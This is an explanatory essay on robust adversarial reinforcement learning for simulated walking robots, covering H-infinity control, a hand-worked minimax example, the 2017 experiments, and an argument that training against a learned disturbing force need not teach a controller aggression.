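# Robust adversarial reinforcement learning for robots, and whether disturbing adversaries teach aggression

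## Controllers, disturbances and what aggression would mean in a robot

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning is a method for training robot controllers in simulation. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues named it in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). One learning program drives the robot. A second one disturbs it, usually by pushing or pulling on its body, and scores higher the worse the robot does. This training is meant to help the controller cope with conditions that were absent from its training, such as a heavier load, a slippery floor or a knock from the side.

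A controller trained this way spends much of its training under attack, so it may learn to act against others as well as to stay on its feet. Finding out whether it does requires experiments, but the answer also depends on what "acting against others" could mean for a machine that only outputs motor commands, so this section first defines the terms.

### A walker and its rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, a scoring rule written by the designers rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. One standard test task, the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, uses a flat two-legged figure with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. The figure can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways.

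The *state* is the momentary condition of the walker and its surroundings. The controller receives 17 numbers about it: the height and tilt of the torso, the six joint angles, and nine velocities. At each step, which lasts 0.008 seconds, the controller chooses an *action*, a set of six torques (turning forces), one per joint. Each step earns a *reward*: 1 point for being upright, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty of at most 0.006 for large torques. The walker counts as upright if its torso is between 0.8 and 2 metres off the ground and tilts by no more than 1 radian, about 57 degrees. The episode ends if the walker leaves those limits, and otherwise runs for 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds.

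The rule that turns the 17 numbers into six torques is the *policy*, nowadays nearly always a neural network. ("Controller" will mean the policy of the robot that the training is supposed to make robust.) Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Without the discount, a walker that moves at 2 metres per second collects about 3 points a step and nearly 3,000 over a full episode. One that falls after 100 steps collects only about 300. The reward contains no penalty for falling, but training still strongly discourages it because the walker loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards.

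None of the 17 numbers describes another robot, and the reward doesn't depend on one. A controller with only these inputs can detect a shove because the shove changes its own robot's velocities. But it can't tell a shove from an equally strong gust of wind using a single reading, which matters when testing for aggression.

All of this happens inside a *simulator*, a program that computes how bodies move from their masses, joints and contacts. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On a physical robot, that would take months of continuous running, with mechanical wear, bad falls and someone always on hand to stand the robot back up. A simulator can run thousands of robots in parallel, and a simulated fall does no damage.

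### Why a good simulated walker falls over

The trouble comes when the policy moves from simulation to hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, from the *performance gap*, which is the difference in return when the same policy runs in both. Nobody can close the reality gap entirely, but a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors can still work on the real machine.

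Some of those errors are wrong numbers. A designer enters a limb's mass slightly wrong, or someone later bolts on a battery, and the policy overshoots because it learned how much torque moves a leg of the simulated weight. Friction changes with wear, moisture and the texture of the floor. Most simulators treat motors as instant sources of torque, whereas real motors lag behind their commands and weaken as the battery drains. Real robots also face pushes and collisions that the simulation never included. Training can make matters worse, since a policy sometimes earns its high return from a flaw in the simulated physics that the real floor doesn't have.

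The most common remedy is *domain randomisation*, training over randomly varied physics in the hope that the real world falls within the range of variation. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly typical recipe for its comparison controller on a 180 cm, 100 kg humanoid. Friction and limb masses range from 60 to 140 per cent of their normal values, the centre of mass shifts by up to 3 cm, and random pushes set the body's horizontal velocity to up to half a metre per second. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) uses the same range for mass, friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.1 and several other variations, and reports that transfer required all of them. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) includes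 random outside forces on the body in its recipe for Bolt, another two-legged robot.

A robot can train under pushes without an adversary. Bao and colleagues cite a biped, the NimbRo-OP2X, that learned to withstand real disturbances by training under random simulated pushes. They also note that if the randomization ranges are too narrow, they don't cover real conditions, and if they are too wide, the policy becomes over-cautious or fails to learn a stable gait. Choosing the ranges is still largely guesswork.

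It may seem odd to treat a wrong mass and a push as the same sort of problem. Cha and colleagues show why one can. They start from the simulator's equation of motion and gather every effect of the altered parameters p into a single term on the right:

$$F_0=u+d(s;p)$$

F₀ combines the original robot's terms for inertia, the effects of joint velocities, gravity and contact with the ground. The right-hand side is the torque u that the controller commands plus an extra torque d, which depends on the state s and represents all the changes to the robot. A leg that is 20 per cent too heavy moves exactly as the original leg would with this extra torque applied. The torque depends on how the robot is moving at that instant, so a random shove only roughly imitates it.

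Pinto and colleagues had built their method on the same idea nine years earlier. Their example is a walker that trains on carpet and then has to cross ice. They argued that it is hopeless to list every way the two environments might differ, but that forces can represent the differences, and a policy that withstands those forces should also be able to cross the ice.

Randomisation can only produce the extra torques that the simulator's own formulas allow. To test how much this matters, Cha and colleagues replaced most of the varied parameters with a small neural network that converts the robot's state into disturbing torques, and drew new random weights for it in every episode. All the controllers trained this way crossed a gym mat 6 cm thick, while all those trained with ordinary randomisation fell. In simulation, with the physics varied beyond the ordinary training ranges, the new controller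 succeeded in 98.4 per cent of runs and the ordinary one in 89.5 per cent. These are the developers' own comparisons on one robot, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to others. The disturbance responds to what the robot is doing, but the network that produces it is not trained to make the robot fall.

The other remedy replaces random disturbances with a learned adversary. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* that randomisation cannot locate the weak points of a particular policy, and that too much of it degrades performance. Many random shoves arrive when the robot is steady enough to absorb them, whereas an adversary rewarded for the robot's failures can learn to find the moments when the robot is unsteady. However, Lee and Lee (2026) point out in *Taming the Adversary* that an adversary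 without limits can push so hard that the controller stops improving.

### The game between them

With two learners, training becomes a game. The *protagonist* is the learner that will later control the real robot, and the *adversary* disturbs the protagonist. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's reward is exactly the negative of the other's, so if the protagonist earns 3 points in a step, the adversary earns minus 3. This is the usual starting point, though some methods differ (Zhang and colleagues use a game that is not zero-sum).

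What the protagonist should ideally find is a *minimax policy*, the policy with the best return against the worst adversary allowed. With μ for the protagonist's policy, ν for the adversary's and R for the protagonist's return, it is the policy that attains

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;R(\mu,\nu)$$

The inner part of the formula gives each policy μ's return against the adversary that lowers it most, and the outer part selects the μ for which that return is highest. Suppose a long, fast stride earns 5,000 in calm conditions but only 1,000 under the worst permitted push, while a shorter stride earns 4,000 and 3,000. The minimax choice is the shorter stride, because only the worst-case returns are compared. The walker gives up 1,000 points in calm conditions and gains 2,000 under the worst push.

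The minimax policy depends on which disturbances are permitted. Pinto and colleagues note that an adversary with no strength reduces training to ordinary reinforcement learning, while one with unlimited strength can always stop the protagonist from doing its task, leaving nothing to learn. Someone therefore has to set a limit on the adversary's strength. In practice, the algorithms only approach the minimax policy. They alternately train each side towards a *best response*, the policy with the highest return against the other side's current policy.

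This mathematics does not require a real opponent. In robust control, the older engineering field the idea comes from, the "adversary" can be an unknown mass or an error in the model. A walking robot with a minimax controller prepares for the worst floor as if someone had chosen it. The formula does not determine whether that preparation leads to behavior directed at other robots.

### Aggression as something one can measure

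Engineers in this literature already use the word "aggressive" to describe disturbances, policies and manoeuvres, without implying hostility to anybody. Lee and Lee write of "overly aggressive disturbances" when an adversary learns faster than the protagonist and the adversary's forces become too large. Bao and colleagues also use "overly aggressive", for policies that ignore the limits of real motors. In Aljalbout and colleagues' survey, aggressive manoeuvres are fast or demanding ones.

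Aggression here means a way of behaving towards another agent, and the term makes no claim about anger or intent. It could be tested by adding a second walker to the track and giving the first controller extra inputs for the other walker's position and joint angles. With its original 17 inputs, the controller could respond to the other walker only through touch. If the two meet and the second walker falls, the fall could show several things, only one of which should be called an aggressive disposition.

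A walker that knocks over a lighter robot in its path may be showing only *defensive robustness*, which means keeping up its own task under disturbance without acting on whoever causes it. An experimenter can test this by recording the forces of the encounter, removing the second robot, and having the simulator apply the same forces at the same points on the first walker's body. If the walker moves as before, it was responding to the forces and not to the other robot. The controller must have trained in some episodes with no other robot present, because otherwise the empty inputs alone could disrupt it. Contact forces also depend on both bodies, so the replay becomes inaccurate once the walker's motion drifts from the recording. The comparison should therefore rely on the first fraction of a second, over many repetitions.

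A walker that steps around a bystander will behave differently once the bystander is gone, so a change in behaviour when the other robot is removed is not by itself evidence of hostility. *Opponent-directed behaviour* must also work by making the other agent do worse. Testing this means comparing how often the second walker falls next to this controller with how often it falls next to a walker that ignores it. A further test reverses the replay, keeping the other robot present but having it exert no force. If the controller still closes in and shoves, it is doing more than resisting a disturbance.

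*Skill* is a separate matter, since a robot may be able to topple another and never do it. Watching it walk will not reveal whether it has this ability. One way to find out is to start rewarding the controller when the second walker falls, and measure how much more training it needs before it causes falls reliably. If it needed much less than a controller that had only learned to walk undisturbed, that would mean it already had most or all of the ability. The test would not show whether the controller had any tendency to use it.

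A robot may also topple another because doing so increases its reward. Contests such as sumo and boxing reward toppling directly, but a reward can favour it even if it has no term for other robots. If the second walker blocks the track, knocking it over raises forward speed, so the plain walking reward is enough to teach the behaviour. To test for this case, researchers can clear a free lane past the other robot, or set the reward for its falls to zero, and continue training. If the robot was toppling the other for the reward, the behaviour should fade.

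An *aggressive disposition* is a tendency to opponent-directed behaviour that persists where it is no longer rewarded. Switching off the reward for toppling and rerunning the same contest cannot test for it. The walker's inputs do not include its reward, and its network normally stays fixed after training, so the controller will behave exactly as it did before. A proper test needs a situation that the controller can distinguish from the one in which toppling was rewarded, such as a second walker standing well to the side while the task is only to walk. Alternatively, the experimenter can continue training without the reward and measure how long the behaviour lasts. The clearest evidence would be a walker that slows down or leaves its course, reducing its own return, to bring down a robot that is not in its way.

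Even then, the cause would be uncertain. To attribute the behavior to the learned adversary, one would need to run the same trials on a second controller with the same inputs and number of training steps, but trained under random pushes of similar strength. If that controller knocks over just as many bystanders, the learned adversary is not the cause.

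## How a controller is trained against a learned disturbing force

Treating disturbances as an opponent comes from H∞ ("H-infinity") control, a branch of control engineering that developed in the 1980s. In the early 2000s, Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought the idea to reinforcement learning by having a pendulum controller and its disturbances learn against each other through trial and error. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues did the same with neural networks on simulated walking and hopping robots. All three approaches use the same game between controller and disturbance, and its simplest version can be solved on paper.

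### Nature as the opponent

An engineer can design a machine's controller for the average disturbance or for the worst one. Designing for the average requires statistics about the disturbances. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros, 2022) describes the popular alternative when there are none, which is to treat the disturbance as adversarial and assume only that its total energy (the sum of the squared disturbances over time) is finite.

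Take a machine whose condition is a single number x, the distance from where it ought to be. The controller applies a correction u, and the world adds a disturbance w. Large errors are bad and large corrections are expensive, so the cost of a step is x² + u². Starting from x = 0, the H∞ controller is the one that makes the worst possible ratio of cost to disturbance energy as small as it can be:

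$$\gamma_*^{2}=\min_{\text{controller}}\;\max_{w\neq 0}\;\frac{\sum_t \left(x_t^2+u_t^2\right)}{\sum_t w_t^2}$$

(Control engineers write γ for this kind of bound. It has nothing to do with the discount factor, for which reinforcement learning happens to use the same letter.)

The ratio becomes a game once the engineer fixes a target γ and asks whether some controller can meet it. A controller meets the target if, for every disturbance, the cost is at most γ² times the disturbance energy, so that the sum of x² + u² − γ²w² never rises above zero. The engineer checks a controller by searching for the disturbance that makes this sum largest, and designs one by searching for the controller that keeps the sum smallest against its worst disturbance. The standard treatment, Başar and Bernhard's *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* (1991; second edition, 1995), sets out the whole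 theory as a zero-sum game between the controller, which minimises the sum, and an opponent, used only for calculation, which chooses the disturbance to maximise it.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose that an error stays as it is unless something acts on it. The next error is then

$$x'=x+u+w$$

and the score of each step is x² + u² − γ²w². The controller tries to keep the total score low and the adversary tries to drive it up. The last term is a charge on the adversary: every push costs it γ² times the square of the push, so a large γ means an adversary that can rarely afford to push hard.

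Doubling the starting error doubles every later error, correction and push, and so quadruples the score. The total score from a starting error x must therefore have the form Mx² for some number M. The score from now on is this step's score plus the total from the next error onwards, which gives

$$Mx^2=\min_u\max_w\left[x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2+M(x+u+w)^2\right]$$

Setting the slope in u to zero gives u = −Mx′, and setting the slope in w to zero gives w = Mx′/γ². Putting both back into the equation of motion, and then into the score, leaves one equation for M:

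$$M^2-M=\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2-1}$$

The controller is u = −kx, where k = M − 1. The *gain* k is the fraction of the error that the controller is meant to remove in one step. Karapetyan and colleagues' general equations for machines with many moving parts reduce to this formula when every matrix equals 1.

Having no adversary corresponds to an infinite γ, which makes the right-hand side 1. Then M = 1.618, and the ordinary optimal controller is u = −0.618x. It removes about three fifths of the error at each step, because removing all of it at once would take too much effort.

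With γ² = 4, the right-hand side becomes 4/3, M rises to 1.758, and the minimax controller is u = −0.758x. The adversary's best play is w = +0.190x, which pushes in the direction of the existing error. From x = 1, the next error is 1 − 0.758 + 0.190 = 0.431 (calculated before rounding). The score is 1 for the error, plus 0.575 for the correction, minus 0.144 for the push, plus 0.327 for everything afterwards, which totals 1.758, equal to M. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) quotes a separate formula from Başar and Bernhard for the worst disturbance against a given linear controller. Here it is w = M(1 − k)x/(γ² − M), which also gives w = 0.190x.

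As γ² falls towards 2, the penalty for pushing shrinks and the gain climbs towards 1. The game breaks down at γ² = 2, where the equation gives M = 2. An extra unit of push adds M to the score through the next error and subtracts γ² as a penalty. Once M exceeds γ², each push adds more than it subtracts, and the adversary can raise the score without limit whatever the controller does. The value 2 also appears with the controller u = −x, which cancels the whole error at once. The next error is then just the latest push, and the score before the penalty is exactly twice the disturbance energy.

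The three controllers can be compared in calm conditions, against the best adversary at γ² = 4, and under a push that never lets up:

| Gain k | Total cost from x = 1, no disturbance | Total score from x = 1, best adversary at γ² = 4 | Cost per step under a constant push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.921 | 3.618 |
| 0.758 | 1.673 | 1.758 | 2.739 |
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The middle controller performs about 3 per cent worse in calm conditions and does best of the three against the adversary it was designed for. The controller with gain 1 is over-prepared for that adversary and performs worse as a result. Karapetyan and colleagues study this effect of caution for linear machines in general. They compare the H∞ controller with one that is given every future disturbance in advance, and prove that the gap in performance stays below a bound that grows with the distance between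 the actual disturbance and the worst one the H∞ controller was designed for. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) puts ordinary and H∞ control at two ends of one scale, the adversary's budget. With a budget of zero, the problem is ordinary optimal control under random noise. With an adversary and no noise, it is H∞ control.

In this game, the robust controller differs from the ordinary one only in that it corrects its own error harder. Both have the form u = −kx, and including the adversary in the design changes only the size of k. The constant push displaces the ordinary controller by 1.618 and the one with gain 1 by only 1, so the robust controller is stiffer, meaning that it gives way less. It cannot do anything to the adversary. This is partly due to how the game is set up, since x describes only the machine's own error and the adversary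 has no state of its own that could get worse. The example therefore proves nothing about robots that can see one another, but it does show that preparing for an opponent can consist entirely of resisting displacement.

### From equations to trial and error

Başar and Bernhard's equations require a mathematical model of the machine and are easy to solve only when that model is linear, as above. A legged robot is far from linear, and its model is always somewhat wrong. Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning both the controller and the disturbing force from experience. They had presented the method in 2000 in a shorter conference paper of the same name, which reports the experiments described here.

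Their main worry was modelling error, which H∞ control can treat precisely as a disturbance generated by the machine's own motion. According to the *small gain theorem*, if a controller keeps the worst ratio of error to disturbance at or below γ, the machine remains stable under any modelling error whose own ratio of disturbance to motion is below 1/γ, provided the modelling error is not itself unstable. In the hand-worked game, suppose the model says that an uncorrected error stays the same, but in reality it grows by 70 per cent a step, so that x′ = 1.7x + u. The missing 0.7x acts as the disturbance w. With the ordinary gain of 0.618, each error is 1.08 times the last, so it grows without limit. With a gain of 0.758 the factor is 0.94 and the error slowly dies out, and with a gain of 1 the factor is 0.7. These last two gains keep the machine stable because they were designed to withstand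 disturbances, although neither was designed for this particular modelling error.

Morimoto and Doya's system has three learning parts. The *actor* is the controller, the *disturber* produces the disturbance, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The actor and disturber both add small random variations to their outputs. When a variation leads to more reward than the critic predicted, the actor shifts towards its own variation and the disturber shifts away from its own. The reward includes a bonus of γ²w² for withstanding a disturbance of size w, which has the same effect as the penalty on the adversary in the hand-worked game.

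The first test used a simulated pendulum balancing near the upright position, where the linear equations apply and the correct solution is known. The critic's estimates converged to the H∞ solution, and the actor and disturber nearly did. Learning started from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable, which helped.

The harder task was to swing the pendulum up from below and hold it upright. Morimoto and Doya trained a robust controller with the disturber and an ordinary one without it, both on a pendulum of 1 kilogram with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The ordinary controller did better and needed fewer swings. When they changed the weight to 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robust controller still got the pendulum up, but the ordinary one failed. They also warned that the method finds no suitable policy if γ is too small, just as the hand-worked game has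 no solution below γ² = 2.

A pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and angular velocity. In *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (2002), Morimoto and Atkeson extended the minimax criterion to a simulated two-legged robot with five links, but they computed the policy from a model of the robot instead of learning it by trial and error. Learning both the controller and the disturbing force on robots that complex was not possible until neural networks and faster simulators were available.

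### The algorithm of 2017

Pinto and colleagues present their method as an extension of Morimoto and Doya's, with neural networks in place of the simpler function approximators. Each player has its own network with two hidden layers of 64 units. At every step, both networks receive the same state, which for the walker introduced earlier consists of 17 numbers. The protagonist outputs six joint torques, and the adversary outputs four numbers that specify a two-dimensional force on each foot. The simulator applies the torques and forces simultaneously and computes the next state. The rewards are zero-sum.

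Training then goes as follows.

1. Both networks start with random weights.
2. The adversary's network is frozen. The protagonist runs a batch of episodes against it, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts the protagonist to raise its return. This repeats a set number of times.
3. The protagonist's network is frozen. The adversary runs its own batches, and the same algorithm adjusts it to lower the protagonist's return.
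4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate, for 100 rounds on the easiest task and 500 on the others. At the end the procedure returns both networks.

Steps 2 and 3 use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a learning algorithm that limits how far one update may change a policy. While one side is frozen, the other has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the opponent as part of the environment. Pinto and colleagues trained one side at a time because solving for the exact equilibrium at every round would take computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. They kept the adversary learning throughout because a protagonist that meets only one fixed adversary can overfit, learning to beat little besides that adversary.

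Suppose the two sides of the hand-worked game alternate in this way, each switching fully to its best response on its turn, with γ² = 4 and the ordinary controller's gain of 0.618 as the starting point. The adversary's best push against that gain is 0.353x. The controller's best response to that push is a gain of 0.840, which overshoots the value from the equations. Pushing gains the adversary little against a controller this stiff, so it drops back to 0.129x. The controller then lowers its gain to 0.718, the adversary returns to 0.224x, and the controller moves to 0.779. The swings shrink, and the gain and push converge to 0.758 and 0.190x, the values from the equations.

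This convergence is not guaranteed. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar give another one-dimensional linear system, in which the alternating scheme makes the machine unstable. Several later methods were designed to fix this.

Limits on force matter more in the 2017 method than in Morimoto and Doya's, which penalized the disturber for every push. The 2017 adversary has no such penalty. Its reward is the protagonist's with the sign reversed, so it gains from any extra force that does harm. The only limit is a maximum force set by the experimenter, which Pinto and colleagues describe as a way to control how pessimistic the training is. Robust training can aim to improve the average return over, say, the worst tenth of conditions, and a stronger adversary has the effect of concentrating training on a smaller and worse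 fraction.

If the adversary is too strong, the protagonist has little to learn from. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, add that on machines that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and that too strong an adversary can make the final policy less robust.

The experimenter also decides where the forces act. In the simplest arrangement, the adversary has the same controls as the protagonist, which Pinto and colleagues compare to a student and an instructor fighting over a car with dual controls. They preferred to aim the adversary at known weak points and give it powers the protagonist lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction or a mass. In the experiments, though, the adversary only applied forces.

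### What the 2017 experiments measured

For each of five standard simulated tasks, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 with TRPO alone, varying the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance events. The returns below are for the best policy of each kind, tested without any disturbance. The ± values are standard deviations.

| Simulated robot | Where the adversary pushes | Best return, TRPO alone | Best return, with adversary |
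|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole hinged on a moving cart | centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer, a chain of three links in thick fluid | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper, a single leg with a torso | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2D | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

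Training with an adversary raised the best return by about 7 per cent on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent on Walker2D, and lowered it very slightly on Hopper and Swimmer. The pendulum task was too easy to separate the methods. Each figure comes from the best of 50 policies, so one lucky run could account for some of these differences. The averages over all 50 are probably a better guide, and they were higher with adversarial training on all four of the harder tasks. On Hopper, results also varied much less from seed to seed. The higher average and slightly lower best return there suggest that, at least on Hopper, the adversary mostly helped runs that would otherwise have gone badly.

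The robust policies outperformed policies trained without an adversary even in tests without disturbances. This is a little strange, because a true minimax policy can't beat the true optimum in calm conditions, and in the hand-worked game it does slightly worse. But TRPO doesn't reliably find the optimum on these tasks. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of training runs on Walker2D produce stable walking. Presumably the adversary made the protagonist practise difficult states it would otherwise have seldom reached, which brought it closer to the best policy than undisturbed practice did.

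For the next test they froze each finished protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained policies held up better. This is the least surprising of the results, because those policies had trained against the same kind of adversary throughout.

The tests with altered bodies and floors bear more directly on the method's original purpose. Masses and friction stayed fixed during training. Afterwards, Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the torso (or, for the pendulum, the pole) and measured the return at each value. They did the same with friction on the three robots that run, hop or walk. The ordinary policies lost much of their return when friction moved away from its training value, and the adversarially trained ones lost less. When both mass and friction changed, on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the adversarially trained policies got higher returns for most combinations.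 On Hopper, the adversary had pushed only on the foot, yet the policy coped better with a heavier or lighter torso. This is good evidence that practice against forces also prepares a controller for errors in the model, which is the idea behind the method.

All of these experiments ran in simulation, so they tested transfer between simulated bodies, not to a real robot. Some later work in the same line has used physical machines. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021) describes a method that includes adversarial changes to the dynamics and applies it to a cart with a pole and a pendulum on a rotating arm, both physical machines with altered masses. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) uses the H∞ game again to train a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers.

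The only baseline was TRPO trained without any disturbance, so the experiments cannot show how much of the benefit came from the adversary's learning and how much from the presence of forces at all. A third set of policies, trained under random pushes of the same strength, would have helped separate the two. The experiments also measured return, which isn't the same as safety. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* that robust methods of this type protect a controller's performance, and that a disturbance aimed at its safety limits could still push it past them.

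Pinto and colleagues also examined what the adversaries had learned on two of the tasks. When the cart was still and the pole was already leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further the way it leaned, as the adversary in the hand-worked game does with its +0.190x. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The cart could counter a push against its motion just by slowing down, but after a push along its motion it has to go faster still to stay under the pole, and may run out of track. On Hopper, the adversary held the robot back while it was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity, which reduced the foot's grip.

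The adversary's pushes depend on the protagonist's state and work by making the protagonist do worse, so its behaviour is directed at an opponent. But the protagonist's network, not the adversary's, goes on to control a robot, and that network was trained to perform well despite the pushes.

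## What the controller and its adversary are each rewarded for

By the end of a training run, the adversary is very good at tripping one particular robot, whose controller has practised against it for hundreds of rounds. Whether the controller can pick up some of that skill depends on which numbers each network receives during training, which the 2017 algorithm specifies.

### An opponent that might as well be wind

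Pinto and colleagues' program records the state, both players' actions and both players' rewards at every step of an episode. It then updates the protagonist using only the state, the protagonist's action and the protagonist's reward. The adversary's force on the walker's foot influences this update only through its effect on the walker.

While the adversary's network is frozen, that effect follows a fixed rule. Let P(s′|s,a,w) be the simulator's probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the protagonist takes action a and the adversary applies force w. Let ν(w|s) be the probability with which the frozen network picks w in state s. For the protagonist, the next state then follows

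$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=\int \nu(w\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,w)\,dw$$

In a certain mid-stride posture, for instance, the adversary might push the left foot back 70% of the time and otherwise leave it alone. The same six torques from the walker then lead to the pushed state 70% of the time and to the undisturbed state 30% of the time. The reward is averaged over the forces in the same way. The walker is then the only learner in the environment, so its problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

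A simulator could easily replace the adversary with a wind whose gusts depend on the walker's posture, with the same probabilities ν(w|s), though no real wind behaves this way. P_ν would be unchanged, so the walker's records would have the same distribution, and with the same random numbers they would be identical. The update depends only on those records, so the walker would learn the same thing from the wind in that round as from the adversary.

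In the hand-worked game, if the adversary is fixed at its best push, 0.190x, the equation of motion becomes x′ = 1.190x + u. This equation describes a machine with no opponent but a fault that makes its errors grow by 19 per cent a step. The penalty for pushing also becomes a multiple of x², which lowers the weight on the error from 1 to 0.856. An engineer who knew nothing of the adversary, and was given only this faulty machine and cost function, would calculate the ordinary optimal controller as u = −0.758x, which is also the minimax controller.

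Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, prove something similar for a game they call probabilistic action robustness, or *action takeover* in plainer words. The robot usually carries out the protagonist's command, but with probability α it carries out the adversary's. They show that the best policy for this game is also the best policy against the worst member of a family of physical laws. Each law in the family mixes the normal effects of the protagonist's command with the effects of some other command, in the proportions 1 − α and α. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also relates takeover to the older practice of planning for a set of possible physical models.

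Unlike natural wind, the adversary retrains between rounds against the walker's latest habits. This makes the practice harder and presumably more useful, but a suitable wind could still have produced each of the updates that shaped the walker's network. The argument would need reworking for an algorithm that trains one player on a forecast of how the other will learn next, which the 2017 method does not do.

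### Reach, payoff and perception

For a walker to learn opponent-directed behaviour, training has to favour an action because of what that action does to another agent. To see when this happens, split the state into x, the walker's own body and surroundings, and y, the other agent's condition, such as where it stands and how far it leans. Then compare two actions that bring the walker itself to the same x′: a plain step, and a step with a shove in it. Let G(x′, y′) be the reward on arrival plus the discounted return from there on. The shove is worth more than the plain step by

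$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[G(x',y'_{\text{shove}})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[G(x',y'_{\text{plain}})\right]$$

and training will favour it only if Δ is positive.

Δ is zero if there is no y or if the shove leaves y unchanged. So the other agent must have a state that the learner can change. This condition is *reach*. Δ is also zero if G is the same whatever the other agent's state, so making the other agent worse off must raise the learner's return. This second condition is *payoff*. The reward can depend on the other agent directly, or the learner can benefit indirectly, as when a robot blocking the track falls and clears the way.

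*Perception* is necessary because opponent-directed behaviour, by definition, depends on the other agent's state. The learner must sense that state or infer it from something it senses, such as a contact force. Without perception, a walker could still learn to lunge because somebody is often within range. That would be dangerous, but it wouldn't be opponent-directed, because the walker would lunge just as often with nobody there.

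These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Training can reinforce a useful shove only after the learner has produced one by trial and error, and a clumsy learner may never do so.

An adversary that is only a force, with no body, fails the test of reach. None of the walker's 17 numbers describes it, and it has no position or balance to disturb. Without y, Δ is zero for every pair of actions that have the same effect on the walker, so the questions of payoff and perception don't arise.

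The equations describe what training reinforces. A network can also behave strangely in situations that were not part of its training, and the equations do little to predict that behavior.

### "But the game is zero-sum"

In a zero-sum game, the adversary loses every point the protagonist gains, so in accounting terms, gaining reward is the same as harming the adversary. But the same would be true of a gambler who bet against the protagonist and paid out a pound for every point it earned, and that bet would not change the protagonist's training. The adversary is in the gambler's position, except that it can also push the protagonist.

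The protagonist's update doesn't use the adversary's rewards, so deleting them from the record of a batch leaves that update unchanged. Deleting them for the whole run would affect the protagonist, because the adversary would stop learning and the forces would be different. Tessler and colleagues' algorithm has no separate rewards for the adversary. One network estimates the protagonist's return, and the algorithm adjusts the protagonist to raise that estimate and the adversary to lower it.

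Some later methods do change the adversary's reward and leave the protagonist's alone. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that an unrestrained adversary keeps driving the robot into hopeless positions from which it learns little. They give the adversary the reward

$$r_a=-\left(r_p+R(s)\right)$$

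where r_p is the protagonist's reward and R(s) adds up warning signs in the robot's state, such as a torso that has sunk too low. The adversary now loses reward when the robot is close to collapse, so it has a reason to ease off. On a simulated running task, this gave higher and steadier returns than an adversary that ignored the warning signs, and an adversary that pushed harder in those moments did serious damage to training. The comparison covers five random seeds on one task. What matters here is that the rewards no longer sum to zero, while the protagonist earns its points exactly as before. If the protagonist had been learning to harm the adversary, this change ought to have altered what it was learning to do. It altered only the pushes.

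### When the protagonist finds a soft spot

In game terms, the protagonist can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a particular half-trained adversary. Suppose the adversary has become good at upsetting long strides but has seldom met a crouching shuffle, and pushes the wrong way when it does. The averaged physics P_ν is then milder around the shuffle, so returns are higher there and the updates move the walker towards it. This is an example of the overfitting that worried Pinto and colleagues.

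This is exploitation rather than aggression, because the walker changes only its own posture and does nothing to the adversary. It would learn the same shuffle from a simulated wind with the same gaps, even with no opponent. The advantage also tends to be short-lived, since the adversary can close the gap in its next round. For an engineer, the exploitation is a training failure, because a walker that relies on such a gap may be no better prepared for ice.

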